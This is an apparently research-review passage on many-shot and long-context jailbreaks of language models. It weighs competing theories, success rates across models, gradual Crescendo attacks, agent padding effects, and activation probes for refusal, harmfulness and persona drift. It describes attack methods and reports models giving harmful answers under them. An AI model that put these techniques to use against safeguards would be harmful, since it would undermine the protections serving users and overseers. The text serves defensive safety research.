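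Researchers would need to measure the opening tokens and the share of harmful answers, and sample enough answers to detect rare failures. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%, which is too high for a service that attackers can query thousands of times. The tests should also vary the format, subject and surrounding cues, and include combinations with other attacks, since these can raise the starting odds of a harmful answer after training has lowered them.

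Finally, the model must still learn from harmless examples. A developer could flatten every curve by making the model ignore its context, but that model would be of little use. Ackerman and Panickssery's method comes closest to meeting these conditions, because it flattened the harmful curve on most of their test sets and preserved learning on their puzzle. They ran it on one 8-billion-parameter model, with at most 48 examples. Repeating the experiment on a current model with a million-token window would show whether the curve stays flat with many more examples.

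## Which safety behaviours give way first?

Within a single model, some behaviours give way long before others. With eight examples in the context, Claude 2.0 insulted harmless users more than half the time but complied with at most 1.2% of the harmful requests in any category. A theory of long-context failure should predict that order, ideally from measurements that don't require running the attack.

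### What the theories expect

In both theories, the examples have to overcome the model's starting odds against a behaviour. If each example has the same effect on those odds, the behaviours that training has suppressed most should need the most examples.

A second predictor is how much each example shifts the model towards the behaviour. In belief updating, this is how much evidence the example gives for one kind of speaker over another. In the weight-update theory, it is how far training on the example would move the final request's activation. An example that shows the behaviour clearly should have a larger effect than one that mixes it with a lot of other content.

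Capability should set a ceiling. Zhang and colleagues, who tested in-context attacks on models that accept images and text, treat a model as having a safe mode and a harmful mode. The chance of a harmful answer is then

P(harmful answer) = p_s + (p_h − p_s) × P(harmful mode | context)

where p_s and p_h are the chances of a harmful answer in the safe and harmful modes. Suppose p_s is 1%, and p_h is only 30% because the model lacks the knowledge to answer most of the requests. Even a context that makes the harmful mode certain would then succeed 30% of the time. The weight-update theory has no equivalent formula, but a push towards compliance can't supply knowledge that is in neither the weights nor the context.

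The last predictor is how close the examples are to the final request, in topic and in position:

| Predictor | Weight-update theory | Belief updating | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger suppression | More examples needed | More examples needed | Harmful answers took more examples than insults, but other differences could explain this |
| Missing capability | More examples don't help | Success has a ceiling | Long contexts can weaken refusals and ability together |
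| Clearer examples | Bigger push | More evidence | Models adopted one-word persona answers almost completely |
| Closer topic | More carry-over | Depends on which speakers the examples suggest | One unrelated category failed, and a mix of other categories worked |
| Closer position | Matters only if the model learns in sequence | Matters only if the speaker can change | Later text has more influence |

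These predictors are not independent, which is a problem for the belief-updating account. Suppose an ordinary assistant complies with 1% of harmful requests and a compliant speaker with 90%. Each example of compliance then multiplies the odds of the compliant speaker by 90. Even if those odds start at one in a million, just over three examples bring them to one to one. Stronger suppression lowers the starting odds, but it also makes the ordinary assistant less likely to comply, so each example of compliance is stronger evidence for the compliant speaker.

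Claude 2.0 kept refusing well past three examples, so each example must have counted as much weaker evidence than the model's own refusal rate would imply. The model may have given less weight to invented conversations, for instance. Researchers then have to estimate the strength of the evidence from a fitted curve, so the theory can't rank behaviours until someone has measured how they respond to examples.

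### Insults, personas and harmful requests

The 2024 results are the best available comparison between kinds of behaviour. Besides psychopathy, Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 on narcissism, Machiavellianism, a desire to acquire resources and the belief that ends justify means. With more than 128 examples, the model gave the undesirable answer almost every time on all four. Its rate of insults passed 90% at about 256 examples. It complied with harmful requests less often in every category, even at 205 examples.

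The model may have adopted the personas almost completely because the persona examples were clearer than the examples of harmful answers. A persona answer is a single word, so each example shows little except which answer fits the trait. A long harmful answer also contains details of subject, layout and style that the model can learn from.

Another possible explanation is that training suppresses insults less strongly, since refusal training concentrates on harmful requests, while the insults came in response to ordinary questions about subjects such as opera and guitars. But nobody has measured how strongly each behaviour is suppressed on a common scale. The NLLs of whole answers can't be used for this because they depend on length.

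Some of the apparent order may come from the scoring, because the tests also differed in difficulty. For insults, an answer counted if the judging model found any part of it rude, mean or irreverent. For harmful requests, a classifier labeled each answer as either a refusal or a potentially harmful response. On yes/no questions, a model that ignored the context and guessed would still give the undesirable answer about half the time.

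Comparing categories of harmful request avoids some of these problems, but the number of examples can differ between categories. In the replication on HarmBench, the attack's success rate varied across six categories, including cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. Anil and colleagues warn against treating a low rate as a sign of robustness. The categories with the lowest rates also had the fewest distinct requests in the dataset, so they supplied the fewest examples to the randomly assembled contexts. The model may have resisted those requests only because the contexts contained few similar examples.

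Refusal rates without an attack may be a poor guide to which safety behaviours give way first. Maple and colleagues provide only partial evidence, because their attacks fit in a single message and don't rely on long contexts. The eight open models they tested rarely gave unsafe answers about child sexual exploitation or indiscriminate weapons when asked directly, but did so more often under attack. Of the eleven categories, indiscriminate weapons and violent crimes had the largest increases in unsafe answers.

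This is partly arithmetic, because a rate that starts near zero has more room to rise. But it also shows why direct requests reveal little about how strongly a behaviour is suppressed. Two behaviours with probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion would probably both look safe in a test of 24 requests, the number Maple and colleagues used for each category. Yet their starting odds differ by a factor of a million, so they could need very different numbers of examples to appear.

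### Does compliance spread from one topic to another?

An attacker may have no examples of the behaviour they want, so Anil and colleagues tested whether examples on other topics would work. They kept the final requests in the deception category and changed the examples. The attack failed when every example came from the discrimination category, but when the examples came from every category except deception, it worked as well as it did with deception examples.

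They then repeated the second test for all four categories, each time leaving out examples from the category of the final request. This lowered the success rate in most categories, though it still rose with the number of examples. Varied examples can therefore replace matched ones, though they are usually less effective.

The failure of the discrimination examples is a problem for the two-mode model. If a model has only one harmful mode, any convincing series of harmful examples should switch it on, and compliance should spread to every topic. Zhang and colleagues support the two-mode model by showing that Qwen3-VL-8B's activations under different contexts fitted two clusters better than one, three or four. However, two clusters could also appear because the contexts were of two broad kinds, with and without a strong harmful pattern.

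Belief updating can explain the result if the theory includes more kinds of speaker. Suppose one speaker complies only with requests about discrimination, another complies with everything, and the model initially assigns the first 19 times the probability of the second. Examples about discrimination can rule out an ordinary assistant, but they fit both of these speakers equally well, so the ratio stays at 19 to 1. The chance that the speaker will comply with a request for deception never exceeds 5%, however many of these examples the context holds. Examples from several categories are evidence against the first speaker, so they can raise that chance much higher.

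This explanation can be tested because it predicts that, with examples from only one category, success on other categories should level off instead of continuing to rise. It doesn't explain the initial ratio, and without that number the theory can't be used to predict which topics will transfer.

The weight-update theory explains this less easily. Training on any harmful answer should change some weights that affect compliance in general and others that affect the topic. With varied examples, many of the topic-specific changes would cancel out, leaving the general ones. Examples from a single category would still produce the general changes, so the theory predicts weaker carry-over, and complete failure only if those changes are very small.

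Work on conditional misalignment showed that fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Narrow training data may generalise differently from narrow contexts, although the experiments on the two used different models and behaviours.

Variety might also help because similar examples repeat the same evidence. Zhang and colleagues add this to their formula by subtracting a penalty γᵢⱼ for every pair of harmful examples, with larger penalties for pairs on the same topic. The total evidence from k harmful examples becomes

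Σᵢ αᵢ − Σᵢ<ⱼ γᵢⱼ

where αᵢ is the evidence that example i would give by itself.

The penalty for each pair of examples would have to shrink as the context grows, and the theory doesn't give a rule for that. If the penalty stayed constant, with every example adding 1 and every pair subtracting 0.02, the total would peak at 25.5 after about 50 examples and return to zero at 101, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of examples. The formula would then predict that doubling an attack from 50 to 100 similar examples removes nearly all its effect.

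Other results contradict the idea that variety itself helps. In the HarmBench replication, attacks succeeded more often when all the examples came from the same category as the request, especially with few examples, which favours a close topic over variety. Kim and colleagues compared contexts on each of six topics, such as crime, privacy and psychology, with contexts that mixed topics. The mixed contexts were not consistently more effective, and no single topic stood out.

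Kim and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from the 2024 study's because they took their examples from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write new ones. If models have already seen the public examples during training, varying the topics may add little. Another feature of Kim and colleagues' experiments could also have hidden the effect of the examples.

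### What if length does the damage?

A context with more examples is usually longer. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effect of length from that of the number of examples in Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, using contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each context ended with one of 50 clearly harmful questions. They had already excluded questions that the models they checked answered without examples.

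In one experiment, contexts of the same length contained either 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. The attack's success rate depended mainly on total context length and rose sharply near the maximum. A second experiment varied the content. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers weakened refusals at least as much as harmful ones did. Ordinary prose, meaningless text and a single repeated example also worked, often better than varied harmful examples.

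These results are hard to reconcile with any theory in which the model learns to comply from examples of compliance, because meaningless text contains no such examples. The mathematical identity behind the weight-update theory still holds, but the implicit update can't be the one that training on harmful answers would produce. Under the belief-updating theory, the model could treat meaningless text as evidence that the speaker is not an ordinary assistant, but that explanation could fit almost any result.

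The evidence that length alone weakens refusals is weaker than it first appears, however. In their main tests, Kim and colleagues began the prompt with an instruction that gave the model a secret role, which was an attack on its refusals. When an ordinary safety instruction replaced it, the models mostly resisted, and the attack success rate rose mainly near the maximum length. Length may therefore weaken refusals mainly by making another attack more effective.

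With the secret role, success peaked at roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again as the context approached its limit. Neither a single power law nor the simple Bayesian curve can produce that shape. Different processes may dominate at different lengths. If so, a curve fitted to short contexts would be useless for predicting success at the longest ones.

Safety training could explain why harmless examples worked so well. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no instruction training. As expected, harmful examples led the base model to give more harmful answers, and harmless examples did not. After instruction training, the model was more resistant to harmful examples but less resistant to harmless ones.

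According to Kim and colleagues, Meta included examples of many-shot attacks in Llama 3.1's safety training. The model may have learned to recognize an attack by its long run of harmful answers, which harmless text lacks. If so, the base model learned from examples much as the theories predict, and safety training then countered this kind of attack. In the trained model, harmful examples would both encourage compliance and prompt refusal, and the attack's success rate would measure only the net effect.

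Other experiments suggest that length alone is not enough. Dai and Patel's extra harmless examples lengthened the context but made the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model less compliant. In the 2024 tests on Claude 2.0, the examples about discrimination failed, while an equal number of varied examples worked.

Length also doesn't explain insults and personas well. Filler might stop a model from refusing, but there is no reason it would make the model insult someone who asked about opera. Filler also couldn't indicate which answer fits a persona in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, where the matching answer was "yes" as often as "no".

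Safety training can fail in at least two ways. A model can lose a trained behaviour, such as refusing, because something disrupts the process that produces it. It can also learn a behaviour demonstrated by examples in the context. Theories of in-context learning apply most directly to the second kind of failure. Many-shot jailbreaks can involve both, and only a comparison with harmless text of the same length can show how much each contributes.

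### Long contexts in agents

The effect of length varies even more between models that use tools. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave AI agents harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding and no series of harmful examples. With random padding after the task, refusals changed in different directions:

| Model | Refusals as padding increased |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
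| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's limit |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high |

It is unclear how far Grok 4 Fast's rate fell, because the paper's abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, but according to its results section the rate halved. Either way, the four models do not all refuse less as the context gets longer.

The agents also became worse at completing tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast was therefore refusing less at a length where it could no longer complete even harmless tasks. This is the clearest case for treating capability as a separate predictor, because a falling refusal rate makes an agent more dangerous only if the agent can still complete harmful tasks.

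An increase in refusals is no more reliable as a measure of safety. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. For example, a model may decline a task because it has lost track of what the task is.

The position of the padding also mattered on the two models they tested for this. Performance on harmful tasks declined more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after, perhaps because the first arrangement kept the instructions closer to the point where the agent had to act. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' refusal example lowered the success rate of gradual attacks on Llama-3.1-8B only from 77.0% to 71.5% when it was at the start of the context, but to zero when it came after the request. None of these experiments changed the distance between a fixed set of harmful examples and the final request, so the effect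 of position on the harmful examples themselves remains uncertain.

Hadeliya and colleagues adapted AgentHarm, a benchmark that covers eight categories of harmful tasks, including fraud and disinformation. Their main results combine the categories, so they show that models differ but not which kinds of tasks an agent stops refusing first.

### Are some model families safer?

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, found that a basic in-context attack worked on Vicuna-7B and Starling-7B, two small open chat models, but failed on Llama models. Adding examples made harmful answers more likely on the Llama models at first, but the probability then levelled off. Xhonneux and colleagues concluded that these models were safe even with a very large number of examples.

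A plateau like this would protect a model in a long context. It contradicts the continuing decline in NLL that Anil and colleagues reported, although their evidence on Llama 2 70B came from yes/no personality questions. A model could easily adopt a persona in one-word answers and still refuse to write harmful instructions.

Model family does not reliably predict how vulnerable a model is, though. Vicuna began as a Llama base model, so its weakness probably reflects its later training. Newer Llama models have also failed. Chen and colleagues' many-shot attack succeeded more often on Llama-3.1-8B than on Qwen2.5-7B, but Kim and colleagues found Llama models generally more resistant than Qwen models. The two groups used different instructions, examples and judges, any of which could have reversed the ranking.

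Even a small change to the instructions can do this. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models against three existing attacks, none of which relies on a long series of examples. They kept each attack prompt fixed and changed only the system prompt, adding a personality description. Without an attack, every model refused every harmful request under every personality.

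When the models were attacked, personality made a large difference. One attack succeeded 2% of the time on Llama-2-7B with no added personality and 58% with a conscientious one. The same attack succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama-3-8B and 90% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, but with an extraverted personality the rates fell to 80% and 38%. Each personality's effect depended on the model and the attack, so none was consistently safe or unsafe.

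Starting odds therefore depend on the setting as well as the model, so a ranking of models under one system prompt may not hold under another. If the same is true of many-shot attacks, a forecast would need separate starting odds for each common setup.

### Repeated examples and gradual pressure

Commercial models show another limit on general rankings. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, against several attacks that use the context. Besides many-shot jailbreaks, these included the gradually escalating Crescendo and X-Teaming, which uses other AI models to plan and adapt a conversation. Without the added defence, the success rates on HarmBench were:

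| Model | Many-shot | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 77.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 48.8% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 46.0% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 57.0% | 36.4% |

The three attacks succeeded at broadly similar rates on each small open model. On the commercial models, resistance to repeated examples was a poor predictor of resistance to an attack spread over a conversation. The gap between many-shot attacks and Crescendo was even wider on AdvBench, where many-shot attacks succeeded 10.1% of the time on GPT-4o and Crescendo succeeded every time.

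Simple versions of both theories have trouble explaining gradual attacks. Early in such a conversation, the model gives answers to which it already assigns high probability and that any ordinary assistant would give. Under either theory, it should learn very little from them.

Gradual attacks may work differently, by making the final request seem like a reasonable next step. That would reduce the persuasion needed rather than add more. The companies may also have trained their models against many-shot attacks after Anil and colleagues described them in 2024. Such training would protect against long runs of harmful examples without helping in ordinary-looking conversations. Chen and colleagues' results can't distinguish between these explanations.

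Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 also reached rates of about 10% with 256 examples (10.7% and 12.1%). Four models with nearly the same rate could be equally resistant, but they could also be failing on the same few easy requests, or the judge could be making the same mistakes on all of them. The main results don't include the success rate for the same requests without an attack, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

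These low rates also do not show that newer commercial models resist repeated examples. GPT-5.4 was still vulnerable to Zhang and colleagues' strengthened examples, although this result cannot be compared directly with GPT-4o's because the requests and examples were different.

### Has anyone predicted the order?

None of the studies described here ranked safety behaviours in advance and then tested the ranking as the context grew. All the explanations of why some behaviours fail before others came after the results.

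The closest attempt at advance prediction is *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), which uses 2,622 attack prompts in eleven harmful categories and one harmless one. The prompts are the final messages of longer attacks, without the preceding conversation, so they don't test the effect of a growing context. Some categories are also too broad to rank behaviours by. For example, self-harm falls under hate speech and weapons under general violence, although developers may train models quite differently on each.

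A small artificial task would be a cleaner first test. *Representational de-collapse* introduces one in which examples in the context progressively overwrite what a model learned in supervised fine-tuning. Because researchers control the fine-tuning in such a task, they could suppress several behaviours by known amounts, predict the order in which they return, and check the prediction.

Predicting the order in which behaviours give way in real models would require three measurements for each behaviour: its probability before any examples, the change produced by the first few examples, and the model's ability to perform it when unrestrained. Researchers would have to publish the predicted order before testing longer contexts, and compare each result with one from harmless text of the same length. If the first few examples predicted the order at several hundred, developers could find their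 weakest safety behaviours without running the longest and most expensive tests on all of them.

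## What changes inside the model as the context grows?

When a long context gets a model to answer a harmful request, the model may still represent the request as harmful but fail to refuse it, or it may now represent the request as harmless, so nothing triggers a refusal. The output doesn't show which of these happened. In the first case, a monitor with access to the activations could still detect the harm. The theories of in-context learning might also predict different internal changes, in which case measuring activations could help to choose between them.

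### One direction for refusal

Early work measured a single direction, so it couldn't separate the two possibilities. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They calculated each model's refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, using activations at the template tokens between the instruction and the answer.

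Removing this direction from a model's activations largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, a small Gemma model declined to describe the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". That answer leaves it unclear whether the direction represents refusal or danger.

The surrounding text still mattered after the direction was gone. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of several models so that they could no longer represent the direction, then tested them on HarmBench with and without each model's default system prompt:

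| Edited model | Harmful answers without the system prompt | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 72B | 79.2% | 78.0% |

On Llama 2, a system prompt prevented most harmful answers even without the refusal direction. So context must be able to affect compliance through some other mechanism, at least in that family. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that one direction does not fully explain refusal.

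### Separating harmfulness from refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that harmfulness and refusal show up at different tokens. The study compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few template markers later. The model's mistakes showed the difference. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations were close to those for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but close to those for accepted requests at the end of the prompt. When it wrongly refused a harmless request, its activations were close to those for other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and to those for refused requests at the end of the prompt.

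Each position gives its own direction, and steering along either one makes a model refuse harmless instructions. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each harmless instruction with a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". They take the second result as evidence that the model's judgement of harm had not changed.

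The evidence is stronger for harmfulness than for refusal. In the comments on the researchers' blog post, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by directly producing words associated with refusal. If it promotes words like "No", the model would give that answer regardless of whether it judged the request harmful. The harmfulness direction doesn't have this problem because it produced "Certainly", which isn't a refusal word.

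Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that this had minimal impact on the harmfulness reading. The training therefore mostly changed how the models responded to harmful instructions and left their representation of harm in place. If reading examples of compliance works like training on them, it should also change a model's responses while leaving that representation in place.

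### What jailbreaks do to each direction

Jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal reading overall in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but some of them left the harmfulness reading high. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, examined three kinds of attack more closely in Llama-3.1-8B. One assigns the model a persona, one rewords the request and one disguises it as computer code. They took readings in a late layer, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly at right angles:

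| Successful attack | Harmfulness before the answer | Refusal before the answer | Harmfulness during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Whether a jailbroken model represents the request as harmful depends on the attack. Under the rewording attack, the model complied even though its refusal reading was high, so a high reading doesn't guarantee a refusal. This result also doesn't fit the paper's own summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction.

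The harmfulness reading returned once the model was writing its answer. Chua and colleagues interpret this as the model detecting harmful content as it produces it, too late to change the answer. By then, though, the harmful text is part of the model's input, so the reading may reflect that text and be weak evidence of how the model had represented the request.

They then fine-tuned models so that harmful inputs activated both directions together, before and during the answer. Averaged over four attacks, success rates fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B. The training also included ordinary refusals of harmful requests, which may explain part of the improvement.

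None of the three mapped attacks builds up context gradually. The closest evidence on gradual buildup comes from conversations that escalate over several turns.

### Gradual attacks make a harmful answer look ordinary

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied five successful Crescendo conversations using two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version hardened with "circuit breakers". Circuit breakers are a form of fine-tuning that changes a model's activations on harmful content so much that the model can't continue normally. They had cut the average success rate of various single-message attacks to 3.8%, but automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time.

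To isolate the effect of context, they kept the final harmful answer identical and varied how many of the preceding turns the model read. A probe then classified the activation at each token of that answer as harmful or benign. They had trained the probes on single requests and answers. On unseen examples of the same kind, the probes were 99.7% accurate for the original model and 99.9% accurate for the hardened one.

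As the context included more turns, the probes classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. Most of the drop usually came from adding just one earlier turn. One of the five conversations did not show this sharp drop, perhaps because its subject differed from those of the harmful examples used to train the probes. The share of tokens classified as harmful rose again when a direct request for the same content replaced the whole conversation.

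Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested which part of the conversation was responsible:

- They put the whole history into a single user message, without the markers that attribute earlier answers to the assistant. The readings were almost identical.
- They stopped the final answer's tokens from attending to the earlier answers. In some conversations the harmful share rose, so those answers had helped to make the final one look benign. In others it barely changed, which suggests that the user's messages did most of the work.

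These results seem to conflict with those of Chua and colleagues, who found strong harmfulness readings while their models answered after two of the three attacks. One explanation is that the answer to a persona prompt or a reworded request still looks out of place in an ordinary chat, while a gradual conversation creates a setting where the same answer seems normal.

But the probes may also be measuring something other than harm. They were trained on harmful answers to openly harmful requests, so they could partly be detecting signs of such a request, which a Crescendo conversation never contains. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much the probes captured harmfulness rather than other differences between single requests and conversations.

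### How a conversation can reverse a reading of truth

Researchers face the same problem with any direction they fit in short contexts and read in long ones. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) is the most thorough study of this problem. It examines how models represent truth, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

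They wrote sets of yes/no questions in which "yes" was the true answer about half the time. Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others concerned the topic of a particular conversation. For each question, they gave the model one input ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No", and recorded the activation at that last word. This let them measure how the model represented both answers, including one it would never have given.

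They fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the generic questions to find the direction that best separated true answers from false ones. The regression gives each question q and answer a a score φ(q, a), which is higher for answers it classifies as true. They summarise a set of questions by its margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

If the true answer to a question scores 3 and the false answer scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3 instead. A negative margin means that the model's activations for false answers now look like its activations for true answers did before the conversation.

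### The opposite-day control

A chat model normally gives true answers, so the direction behind this measure may separate the answers the model is supposed to give from those it isn't, rather than true from false. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with wrong answers. Its accuracy on generic questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin became negative. A direction for ethical judgements reversed in the same way. They saw similar reversals in Qwen3 14B.

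They therefore refitted the factuality direction on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, with labels that always marked what was actually true. The expected answer is true only half the time in this set, so it no longer helps the regression. Only a feature that predicts truth under both kinds of prompt can do well. They used this new direction for the main results.

### What the conversations changed

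They then had Gemma read two conversations that it had not taken part in. One was a published exchange about whether a model is conscious. In the other, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both cases, the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

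| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

Whether a language model has experiences is contested, so the "true" answers about consciousness are open to dispute. The chakra conversation mostly avoids this problem, and its effect was larger.

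The contrast with generic questions may be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers chose which layer to read partly by how well the direction worked on generic questions after these same conversations. But the topic questions had lower margins than the generic ones at every layer where factuality could be read reliably, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the result.

Further experiments narrowed down what causes the reversal:

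- **Authorship made little difference.** When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the margin reversed much as it had with the borrowed text. The invented exchanges in a many-shot jailbreak rely on the same indifference to who wrote them.
- **Fiction had much weaker effects.** After a user asked for a science-fiction story and received one about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin hardly moved. A story about a language model that becomes conscious moved it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did.
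- **The reading followed the role.** In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed.
- **The change was partly reversible.** They added one more exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the model criticised its own earlier answers. The margin for chakra questions moved back towards the truth, but stayed on the wrong side.

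The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Larger models may adapt more to context, or the smallest one may be worse at following long conversations.

Lampinen and colleagues think these results fit a model playing a role better than one changing its beliefs. They measured factuality after the answer was already in the input, so they can't show that this direction causes the model to choose one answer over another.

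A separate steering experiment used a different direction, which was fitted just before the answer and predicted whether the model would say "yes" or "no". With no conversation in the context, steering along this direction made "yes" more likely. It still did so after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it made "no" more likely on questions about chakras. A safety intervention tested only in short contexts could therefore have the opposite of its intended effect in a long one.

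### Does a changed reading mean a changed concept?

A probe fitted at the start of a conversation can also mislead because it never measured the intended concept. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answer to a question was correct, then left it unchanged as the conversation continued. If the probe measured truth, its score should not rise when the model repeats an error. But when the model repeated a wrong answer after being asked to answer again, the score rose on 79 of 80 distinct questions. It also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it.

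The probe therefore seemed to track which answer the model was sticking to. This finding held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and had some support in Llama-3-8B, but none in four other models. A probe for harmfulness could be misread in a similar way. If its reading for a request falls after 200 harmful examples, the model may no longer represent the request as harmful, or the examples may have changed some other feature that the probe relies on.

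### The model's character

Besides directions for properties of a text, such as truth and harmfulness, there are directions that describe the character the model is playing. A persona vector is a direction for one trait, such as a tendency to flatter. Researchers can extract one automatically from a written description of the trait, then use it to steer the model or monitor the trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) uses persona vectors to look for behaviours that prompting alone doesn't reveal.

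In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the method from single traits to whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged each model's activations over its answers in each role. In all three models, the main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the ordinary assistant. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers as its usual self minus its average activation over the other roles.

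The axis affects safety. Prompts that gave the models a harmful persona produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question asked directly. Steering the models towards the assistant end of the axis significantly reduced the harmful answers. The steered models often still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer instead of refusing, so the axis does not simply measure refusal.

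Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model's position on the axis predicts later harm. The model took on one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question, then received a harmful question in the second turn. The further its first answer was from the assistant end, the more often its second was harmful. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

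### Drift without an attack

To see how a model's position changes during a conversation, researchers ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation and another AI model playing the user. All three models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, although no one was trying to jailbreak them.

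The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the change from one answer to the next. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. If so, the shift doesn't accumulate the way the effect of many-shot attacks seems to. However, a message from a therapy conversation also indicates that the conversation is about therapy, so it could predict the model's position even if the whole history were responsible. Keeping the last message fixed and changing the history, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did with the last answer, would separate the effect of the message from that of the history.

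More context can also return a model to its assistant role. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and answered several unethical requests. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. This supports Dai and Patel's suggestion that harmless examples weaken many-shot attacks on some models by reinforcing the role of a harmless assistant.

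The researchers then kept the models from leaving the normal range. Let v be a vector of length 1 along the axis and τ the lowest position they allow. At several layers, they replaced each activation h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5, this moves an activation at position 3 up to 5 and leaves one at position 7 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, the intervention reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. Compared with the correlations, this is better evidence that position on the axis contributes to harmful behaviour.

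Where researchers take the reading also matters. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) repeated one of these conversations in Qwen 3 32B with and without the limit. The readings along the axis at the user's tokens were almost the same in both runs, so they appeared to have little to do with the character the model was playing in its answers. This was a preliminary experiment on a single conversation, but if the result holds more generally, a measurement taken at the end of a harmful request could miss a change of character that appears only when the model starts to reply.

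### What should move, according to each theory?

In their simplest forms, both theories predict that refusal should weaken while the representation of harm stays intact. Under the weight-update theory, this follows from Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning result. Under belief updating, the examples are evidence about who is speaking. Whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on who answers it, so the model should change its representation of the speaker, not of the request. Finding this pattern in a many-shot attack would therefore favour neither theory.

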